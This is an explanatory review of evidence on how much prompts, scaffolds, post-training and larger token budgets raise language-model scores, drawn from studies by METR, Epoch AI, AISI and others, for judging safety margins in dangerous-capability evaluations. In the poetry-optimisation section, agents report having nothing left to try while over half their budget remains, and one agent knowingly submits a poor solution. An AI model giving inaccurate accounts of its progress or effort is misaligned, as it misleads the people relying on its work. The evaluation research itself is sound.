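The survey includes Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM language models on scientific papers with the mathematical notation kept intact. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Minerva model with 8 billion weights beat the PaLM model with 540 billion, which had taken 67 times as much compute to train. This supports an estimate that the fine-tuning improved performance on MATH by more than a 67-fold increase in training compute would have.

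Davidson and colleagues tried to replace this bound with an exact estimate. They fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of training compute and extended it until it reached Minerva's score. The estimate was 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone, and 1,200,000 when Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer.

Getting there requires extending the line to about 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM model, or more than 2,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that scores don't follow a straight line. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, the same two enhancements improved scores as much as a 6-fold increase in training compute would.

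The measure compares an enhancement with extra training, so it grows without limit on tests where extra training hardly helps. It can also come out far too low. On a set of algebra questions called Aqua, a model with 175 billion weights did worse than one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score implied less compute. Chain of thought raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but its calculated gain was 0.05, which would suggest serious harm.

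A bare language model can't browse the web or run a program, however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists for tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate for most scaffolds. They suggest comparing one agent with another instead, but found little data on this. So the survey is least informative about the kind of change that produced the largest gains in the retests, where a model got tools and could see its own earlier work.

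### Why many of the estimates are probably too high

The estimate for chain of thought fell sharply when Davidson and colleagues repeated it with other data. The original figure of 9 came from PaLM, whose largest model had seen too little text for its size. This made it weaker than its compute should have allowed, and so easier to match. With newer models from Anthropic, which had probably been trained more efficiently, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests, all except Aqua. Part of the fall may come from the choice of tests, since most of the newer ones involved less mathematics.

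Two estimates compare models from different families, which differ in more than compute. One of them measures the gain from learning from a larger model, based on a small model called Orca that roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used a middle value of 10.

Researchers also tend to choose tests on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model if their own model does better. The survey adds to this bias because Davidson and colleagues normally kept the comparison with the highest gain when a benchmark offered several valid ones.

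The largest figure in the survey's main table, over 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. It is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what OpenAI had trained the model to maximise. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests. The figure is the product of two gains, 30 and 130, but a footnote gives 520, the product of 4 and 130.

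Many of the estimates are lower bounds, so the true gain on a given test may be higher than the table shows, but this doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tests. The baselines also make the estimates harder to apply to released models. One method that had models write their own programming exercises scored above 22, but the comparison was with a model that had not been fine-tuned for code. Later gains would be smaller if the developer had already done such fine-tuning before the first evaluation.

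### Combining several enhancements

A user can apply several enhancements to the same model. If their gains multiplied, a prompt with solved examples (26x), chain of thought (9x) and a verifier (26x) would together be equivalent to about 6,000 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues doubt that the gains multiply. Two enhancements often fix the same mistakes, so the second adds less. They had too few studies of combined enhancements to check.

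The best experimental evidence on whether gains multiply comes from changes to model training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without a series of improvements made over the past decade. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x. Prompts and scaffolds may combine differently, but this result is a reason not to multiply their gains without testing them together.

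### An attempt to forecast growth

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn estimates like these into a rate of growth. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced models. They wanted to know how much more capable a model might become in the years after someone publishes or steals its weights.

They added newer enhancements to the survey's list, dated each one and guessed the factor it would be worth on an "average task". Web browsing, for example, seemed to be worth a factor of about 20 for answering questions but much less elsewhere, so they entered it as 8. They then guessed how well each enhancement would combine with earlier ones of the same type. Toolformer, worth a factor of 7 by itself, overlapped a lot with existing tools, so they raised 7 to the power 0.3 to get 1.8. Multiplying the total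 for tools by 1.8 took it from 9 to 16.

To combine the five types, they ranked the totals from the highest, C₀, to the lowest, C₄, and calculated

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

Each smaller total therefore counts for less. The final totals, for late 2023, were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000, while multiplying them would give about 860 million.

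The result depends heavily on M, which Lifland and colleagues chose mostly by judgement. Raising M from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the combined gain from about 1,200 to about 2.4 million. Their central estimate was that the total had grown tenfold per year, but values of M they considered defensible gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold.

Even the central total may be too high by their own reasoning. They argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the gain on that task below 10,000. Other tasks might allow larger gains, but 45,000 is high for an average task.

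Growing running costs also account for some of the trend. Lifland and colleagues meant to include only enhancements that make a model at most 100 times more expensive to run, but their table includes the verifier, at 200 times, and LATS, which they estimate at about 160. They acknowledge that growth would be slower in a forecast that held running costs fixed, though they expected enhancements missing from their list to roughly make up for this.

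One example encouraged them to think that enhancements combine well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, they credited the ReAct prompting method with a gain of 9 points, LATS with 39, and the two together with 49. However, Davidson and colleagues had calculated the same 39 points by subtracting ReAct's score from that of LATS. If the 39 points are measured from ReAct's score, the two separate gains would add up to roughly the joint gain however well the methods combined.

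Lifland and colleagues did not want readers to take the tenfold rate too seriously. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that compute-equivalent gain "has serious flaws". They recommended running experiments that keep the base model fixed, and mostly tracking raw performance instead of converting it into compute. Their advice seems right for a company deciding whether to release a model, which needs to know what score the model could reach on a dangerous task. Converting that score into compute only adds another uncertain step.

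### Later estimates for reasoning models

The most important enhancement since the survey is reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers and it learns to think at length before replying. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that reasoning training improved models about as much as using 10 times the training compute would have, with a range of 1 to 100 times.

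Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided this by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably based on. For o1 and GPT-4o, this ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. An S-shaped curve is better than Minerva's straight line because it levels off before 100%, but Epoch AI had few models to fit it to.

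Epoch AI also had to guess which models to compare. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI also assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added.

Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could estimate the effects of training and longer thinking separately. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. A user without access to the weights could obtain only the gain from longer thinking. The split is rough because even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

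A factor of 10 is well within the range Davidson and colleagues found for older enhancements, so the later estimate isn't evidence that single enhancements have become much more powerful. Reasoning training does help with more kinds of task. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. However, benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks.

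Reasoning training also leaves users less to gain from adding chain of thought. In 2022, users added it to finished models, but developers now train models to do it before release. A reasoning model's first score therefore already includes most of the benefit if testers leave thinking on and allow enough tokens. Applying the old estimate for chain of thought to such a model would count the same gain twice.

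The costs have changed as well. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually cost very little compared with the original training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for everything afterwards, but compute for the later stage was growing much faster. Epoch AI expected that tripling the later stage would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget. Outsiders can still write a better scaffold cheaply, but they may no longer be able to afford the training that developers now do after the initial stage.

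### Gains from running a model for longer

Several of the survey's largest gains came with much higher running costs, so extra computation may explain them better than clever design does. *How well does RL scale*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a way to check this, with an educated guess that running a model with 1,000 times more compute gives about the same benefit as training it with 100 times more. If the relationship holds at other scales, multiplying running compute by a factor of I gives a compute-equivalent gain of I^(2/3).

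| Enhancement | Increase in running compute | Gain predicted by I^(2/3) | Gain in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, a million samples instead of a thousand | 1,000× | 100 | Over 100 |
| Verifier | 200× | 34 | Over 26 |
| LATS on HumanEval | 80× | 19 | Over 10 |

The predictions are close to the survey's lower bounds, though the true gains could be well above those bounds. If the gains are close to those bounds, a user could expect most of the same benefit from sensibly spending more on each task. Toolformer and Minerva are exceptions because they improved scores without making the model more expensive to run.

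Ord is less optimistic about reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues from OpenAI's published results that developers must increase this training by 10,000 times to match the benefit of using 100 times more compute to run the model. By the same conversion, that benefit would equal the gain from multiplying initial training compute by about 22. The gains so far were affordable because developers started from very little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data behind this comparison are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

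### Whether an estimate carries over to larger models

Most of the survey's estimates come from models that are now small and old. They would apply to current models only if each enhancement were equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale, and experiments suggest that some enhancements are not.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how initial training affects later gains from reinforcement learning in language models that play chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more initial training started out stronger and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

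The improvement depended on how many attempts the models had. With one attempt per puzzle, reinforcement learning helped throughout. With 16 attempts, the larger models barely improved, and some got slightly worse. On easy puzzles, the training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already tended to make, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out moves the model had almost never made. A tester who allows many attempts may therefore find that reasoning training is worth much less than Epoch AI's factor of 10.

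Bigger models don't always gain more. In the Anthropic data, chain of thought did not help noticeably more at 175 billion weights than at 52 billion, except on Aqua. Lifland and colleagues also note that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 benefited less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5.

Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains from model design can depend heavily on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Published estimates of the same change can also differ. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimates that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, improve efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2.

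Growth rates also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% per year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers of the same size. The tenfold annual growth in Lifland and colleagues' forecast has a similar weakness, because it is measured from the bare models of 2020. Such a total can keep rising even if a newly released model has little left to gain because many of these enhancements are already built in.

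## Evaluators' experiments with better prompts and scaffolds

To measure directly how much a finished model can still improve, an evaluator can keep the weights and tasks fixed and try to raise the score. METR has done this twice and found little improvement both times. Later experiments have found gains several times larger, and researchers disagree about which result is typical.

### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

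In March 2024, METR studied how much safety margin an evaluation should include for later improvements to the model. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and rough estimates of unknown quantities. It ran a series of agents on these tasks using three versions of GPT-4: the base model before any post-training, the first release version, and the June 2023 update. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model.

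METR also wrote four scaffolds, each more complex than the last:

- "Basic" reads actions from the model's text and can run only Bash commands and Python.
- "Chat" uses OpenAI's own message format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- "All tools" adds file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- "All tools + RM" has the model propose eight actions at every step and takes the one that a reward model rates highest. The reward model is a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

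With the basic scaffold, the base model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work on the scaffold raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Both scores have a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, which is twice the gain METR measured. The real range is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks.

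The experiment avoided two problems that affect many of the retests. METR did no development or training on these tasks, so it couldn't have overfitted to them. Each agent could also submit only once and got no feedback. The budget of 500,000 tokens per task was large enough that scores had stopped rising before agents reached it.

METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be wrong. They might be too high for two reasons:

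- It chose tasks that it expected to be of suitable difficulty for these agents. For some families, it ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent first and kept the family only if the agent solved something. This may exaggerate the differences between agents.
- It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. A better prompt would have raised the 5% and reduced the gain it credited to OpenAI.

Other limits could make the estimates too low:

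- OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on tasks more like these than like dangerous ones, so dangerous tasks may leave more room for easy improvement. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, and cybersecurity made up 2%.
- METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which limits the kinds of training available.
- It skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.
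- It developed its methods on GPT-4 and reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with its own. This would exaggerate the difference between the two models, and so make the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has competently trained the model to act as one. It was easy to make an agent worse, however, and two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

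### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

By 2026, AI companies were selling coding agents with elaborate scaffolds, and some people suspected that METR's simpler scaffolds were limiting models' performance. In February, METR compared the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the company's own product, Claude Code, with its time horizon in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared OpenAI's GPT-5 in that company's product, Codex, with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 had done better with Triframe.

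Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. To make each sample, the evaluator draws tasks and runs at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. Repeating this many times shows how much the comparison depends on the particular tasks and runs used.

The 50.7% is close to an even split. The 14.5% means Triframe did better in about 85% of samples, which is weak evidence that Codex was worse, as a standard two-sided test would require 97.5%. Both percentages are shares of samples, not tasks, and they don't measure the size of the difference. Noisy measurements can also produce a result near 50% even when one scaffold is better.

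METR checked whether it had treated the commercial scaffolds unfairly. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

METR's versions of both products had minor flaws, and prompts that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have helped moderately. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex. It doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would equal about seven months of progress at the pace measured in 2025.

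Claude Code and Codex may also have been a poor fit for the test, because people usually supervise them and METR ran them unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's finding therefore applies to unattended work, and a programmer who checks in regularly might get better results from Claude Code than from ReAct.

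### Scaffold effects on other tasks

Results from independent tests have mostly matched METR's when all the scaffolds were competent. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. However, one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so using more tokens does not guarantee better elicitation.

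*BankerToolBench* (2026) also found that, in investment banking work, the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on 36 AI research tasks and found that switching scaffolds changed a model's best score in three attempts by at most 0.035, and its average score by at most 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1. A better scaffold made some models more consistent, which matters less to a user who can retry.

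The same paper reports an attempt to build a better scaffold automatically. A stronger model analysed an agent's behaviour on three tasks and revised the agent's scaffold over four rounds. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on related tasks, and by 0.03 on related tasks with a different model. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

The benefit also depends on the model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten Chinese open-weight models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and a full-featured one, OpenCode. On a set of software bugs, OpenCode's advantage was 6 points for the weakest Qwen model, 2.7 for the strongest Qwen model and 0.6 for the strongest DeepSeek model.

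The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a whole program by studying how a working copy behaves. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Claude Code, used here with other companies' models, raised the score of the strongest Qwen model from 42.9% to 52.3% and that of the strongest DeepSeek model from 45.1% to 52.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that scaffolds help less with bug fixing because developers have trained models specifically for it. They ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made the scaffolds more helpful than they would be in normal use.

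They also added features to the minimal scaffold one at a time. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, raised the Qwen model's score by 5.9 points. General-purpose helpers lowered the score, and compressing the agent's history to save space lowered it by 4.9 points. This fits the conclusion of *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, that a well-designed interface matters more than the number of features.

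Scores differ much more when one of the scaffolds suits the task poorly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% respectively. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. These gaps show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a score, so they aren't evidence that improving a competent one would add 34 points.

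### Optimisation tasks on which scores doubled

In a June 2026 experiment, simple changes to prompts and scaffolds roughly doubled scores on a less familiar kind of task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge liked. The agent could learn the judge's taste only by submitting poems for scoring, and the number of scores was limited.

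An agent can do better at such a task by using more of its budget or by learning more from each score. Suppose an agent may request 10,000 scores but stops after 2,000, having improved its poems by 2 points. It could improve them by 4 points by continuing to 4,000 scores at the same rate, or by learning twice as much from the first 2,000. The experimenters called the amount of budget used "propensity" and the improvement per unit of budget "efficiency".

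The prompt changes mostly improved efficiency. The most effective change was a short note telling the agent that it could learn the judge's taste and that near-perfect scores were possible. The note alone raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale, with a budget of 1,000 scores. Agents given the fuller prompt, which added strategy advice, used no more scores than before.

Getting agents to use more of the budget was harder. When one scaffold didn't let agents finish until they had used 95% of their scores, they wasted them by rescoring old attempts in large batches. Another scaffold responded to every submission with an instruction to keep working. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually reported that it had nothing left to try, although on average more than half the budget remained.

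Replacing the agent whenever it submitted worked better. A fresh copy took over with a summary and all the earlier files. Frequently compressing the agent's history had a similar effect. Both methods helped even with small budgets that agents already used almost entirely, so they must also have improved efficiency. But the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. How much of the gain came from using more resources, rather than using them better, therefore depends on which resource one counts. The agents made better use of scores partly by using more computation, which AISI's budget studies vary directly.

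Compressing the history helped on the poetry task but hurt on ProgramBench, possibly because it changed how long the agents persisted. Agents with compressed histories took 41% to 62% fewer steps on ProgramBench but kept going for longer on the poetry task. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that compression discarded details the agents needed later. Rebuilding a program depends on many exact details, while working out a judge's taste may depend more on fresh ideas.

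The doubling may overstate what an ordinary user could achieve. The note about near-perfect scores gave the agent true and useful information that the experimenters had because they designed the task. An attacker facing a real system wouldn't know whether success was possible, but could still tell the model that it was. The experiment also covered only one type of task and five judges, and it used the same judges to compare methods and to produce the headline result. Some other ideas failed, including a manager agent that divided the budget among assistants and a long instruction to try really hard.

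*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also found that cheap improvements had a large effect. With less than $36 of computing time, the researchers raised an open-weight model's score on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The baseline agent solved 58% of the tasks, so the improved one solved at least 81%.

Part of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the baseline had only one. Wei and colleagues found the clearest improvements where the agent could start again after a failure and could tell when it had succeeded. A real target that locks an account after several wrong passwords doesn't allow this kind of retrying. Their test set also had only 36 tasks, so each one changed the score by nearly 3 percentage points.

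### Whether reasoning models gain less from prompts

As expected, a reasoning model gained the least from better prompts in tests by Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven sets of science, mathematics and medical questions. The best of four alternative prompting methods added 2.3 points to the average score of o3-mini, the only reasoning model, and between 4.8 and 12.6 points to the scores of the other five.

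Asking the models to reason step by step produced nearly all of the group's gain, raising the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Software that searched automatically for better instructions and examples raised it only to 66.3%. For o3-mini, the best method didn't ask for reasoning at all. Its gain was also the smallest in log-odds, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why it gained less than the others.

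Prompting techniques can lose value even without reasoning training. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on Python programming tasks. The newer GPT model gained little from structured prompts and sometimes did worse with them, but the newer Qwen model still gained substantially. All of these models were old by 2026, so the result is better evidence of the direction of change than of how current systems behave.

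Other studies found that reasoning models gained more from better prompts than ordinary models did. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (Srivastava and Yao, 2025) tested models on finding events in text and labeling who did what to whom. After automatic prompt optimization with 120 training examples, two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gained about 23 points, compared with 14 for GPT-4o and 20 for GPT-4.5. With only 15 examples, the reasoning models gained about 8 points and the others 5 to 7. *PromptFlow* (2025) also reports a larger improvement for a reasoning model than for an ordinary one, on classifying text and finding names in it.

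The gains in event extraction are probably somewhat inflated, because Srivastava and Yao picked the best prompt using the same 100 examples on which they reported these scores. They did this for all four models, so it doesn't explain why the reasoning models gained more.

The studies are compatible if prompts give two kinds of help. Some tell a model how to think, which a reasoning model already does. Others tell it something it couldn't have worked out, such as the unwritten rules that human annotators followed when labelling events. A reasoning model may be better at applying such rules once it has them. The missing sentence in Project Naptime's prompt, which told the model to exploit a vulnerability, and the note about near-perfect poems were both information of this second kind. An evaluator can therefore spend less time prompting a reasoning model to think, but must still tell it what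 counts as success.

### The dispute over unused ability

Some researchers believe that current models have large abilities nobody has yet drawn out. They argue that companies move on to the next model before they have explored the last one, and that users discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. To find a model's real limit, an evaluator would have to anticipate techniques that others will take years to invent. Their best experimental evidence is the poetry experiment and the gains made with few resources on hacking tasks. They can also point to the small shop that Claude ran badly for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic judged that better tools and prompts would probably have prevented many of the mistakes.

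Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning now draws out most of the capability that is easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. Their best evidence is METR's two experiments. Sceptics also ask for examples of useful tasks that current models fail but could do with a better scaffold. In their experience, a model that can't fix a difficult bug usually doesn't understand the problem well enough. Those who expect larger gains answer that nobody in 2020 could have listed the techniques of 2023, so the lack of examples proves little.

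Scores that Hu and colleagues collected from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard allow a rough test of these claims, by showing whether an old model with the best available scaffold can match a newer one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.4% of the tasks with the OpenHands scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4, released about three months later, solved 64.9% with the minimal scaffold, so the better scaffold was worth slightly more than three months of progress. With OpenHands, however, the newer model solved 70.4%. These results support the sceptics on bug fixing, although a scaffold that nobody has written yet might do better.

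METR's results are also weaker evidence against unused ability than they first appear. OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did, and developers later got another large improvement from reasoning training. So although METR found only a small gain in 2024, further training could still bring out or add a good deal of ability. The experiment only indicates how much a small team could achieve with a few scaffolds.

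The size of a gain depends heavily on what the weaker setup lacked:

| Model and test | What the weaker setup lacked | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's 195 tasks | Post-training | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, small SWE-bench Verified | A scaffold suited to software | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, small SWE-bench Verified | A scaffold suited to software | 1.4 |
| Open-weight model, InterCode-CTF | Extra attempts and other cheap improvements | At least 1.1 |
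| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | A full-featured scaffold | 0.57 |
| Strongest Qwen model, ProgramBench | A full-featured scaffold | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, METR's 195 tasks | More tools and a way to choose among actions | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | A full-featured scaffold | 0.25 |
| o3-mini, seven sets of questions | A better prompt | 0.11 |

Gains were above 1 where the weaker setup lacked post-training or a suitable scaffold, or where the stronger one allowed extra attempts. The other gains were all below 0.6 and came from refining a setup that already worked reasonably well. The table leaves out the poetry scores because they aren't success rates. The poetry agents were held back instead by stopping early or exploring too little. METR's agents in 2024 stopped improving well before their budget ran out, so more persistence would probably have helped them less.

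Models' familiarity with the task could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Developers have put enormous effort into training models to write code, and less into training them to run a shop or learn a stranger's taste. One cautious approach is to assume that, with enough work, a model could do as well on an unfamiliar task as it does on comparable tasks it has trained for. Comparable tasks are hard to identify, but the assumption gives a provisional upper estimate of the model's performance when nobody has put much effort into elicitation.

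Some dangerous abilities get more relevant training than others. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so developers may already have brought out much of a model's hacking ability by training it to program. They have less reason to train a model to help someone plan a biological attack, so evaluators who test for that ability should be slower to assume that the gains would be as small as METR's.

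## Experiments with larger token budgets

Giving a model more tokens is the simplest way to improve its performance, because it requires no new prompt or scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect for AISI in June 2026. Their main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks, and they added AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without, except on the hacking tests, which always gave feedback.

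Larger token budgets raised scores by more than 10 percentage points on some benchmarks and barely changed them on others. The gain depended largely on how high the score already was with the usual budget and whether the model could detect its own errors.

### How a success curve is built

A success curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. Testers give every run a large budget, note how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer, and count the run as a failure at any smaller budget. They therefore don't need separate runs for each budget.

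Suppose a model attempts a task five times. One run succeeds after 400,000 tokens, one after 1.5 million, one after 6 million, and two never do. The score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 2 million and 60% with 10 million. The score can't fall as the budget grows, because a run that reaches the correct answer still counts as a success if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one.

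In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes a weakness in this shortcut. A model told it has only a million tokens may work differently from one told it has ten million. Cutting off a long run after a million tokens may therefore understate the score for that budget and exaggerate the gain from a larger one. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

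McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at each benchmark's typical published token budget with scores at their own, larger limit. Where published budgets varied, they used the top of the range as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
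| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across models and feedback conditions. The last column assumes that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget. On that assumption, the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. A tenfold increase would add about 9 points, more than it would on Humanity's Last Exam.

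Gains varied widely between models. Because gains can't be negative, standard deviations this large mean that at least one model must have gained more than 20 points on FrontierMath, and at least one on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it uses only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points. The newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training.

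In log-odds, the average gain was about 0.5 on both FrontierMath (from 51% to 62.5%) and Humanity's Last Exam (from 30% to 42%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about as much on SWE-bench Verified from a full-featured scaffold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller because it started from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of their gains.

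The 25% is also probably a relative increase, because the same post gives 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, where the average gain was only 12 points even when starting from 64,000 tokens. Models averaged about 66% on the software benchmarks at the largest budgets, so a relative increase of 25% there would be about 13 points, or 0.5 in log-odds.

Which of the two starting points is right depends on the score a reader wants to correct. Published TerminalBench tests give the model between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 1 to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro tests allow 50 to 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. A larger budget could raise a score from the bottom of these ranges a lot, but might hardly change one from the top. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 give no token limit.

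### Which curves were still rising

If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the same setup could achieve. To find such curves, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the token limit, y(L), with the score at half the limit, y(L/2), and calculated

[y(L) − y(L/2)] / log₁₀(2).

This is the gain a tenfold increase in tokens would bring at the pace of the last doubling. They counted a curve as levelled off if this gain was below 1 percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

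By this rule:

- On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.
- On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.
- On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving for longer.
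- On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens without feedback. With feedback, Opus 4 was too.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, the results were mixed and showed no clear pattern by age or developer.
- On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

One or two lucky runs can decide whether a model's curve counts as rising. Each model made 430 runs on TerminalBench under each feedback condition, so two late successes are enough. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough.

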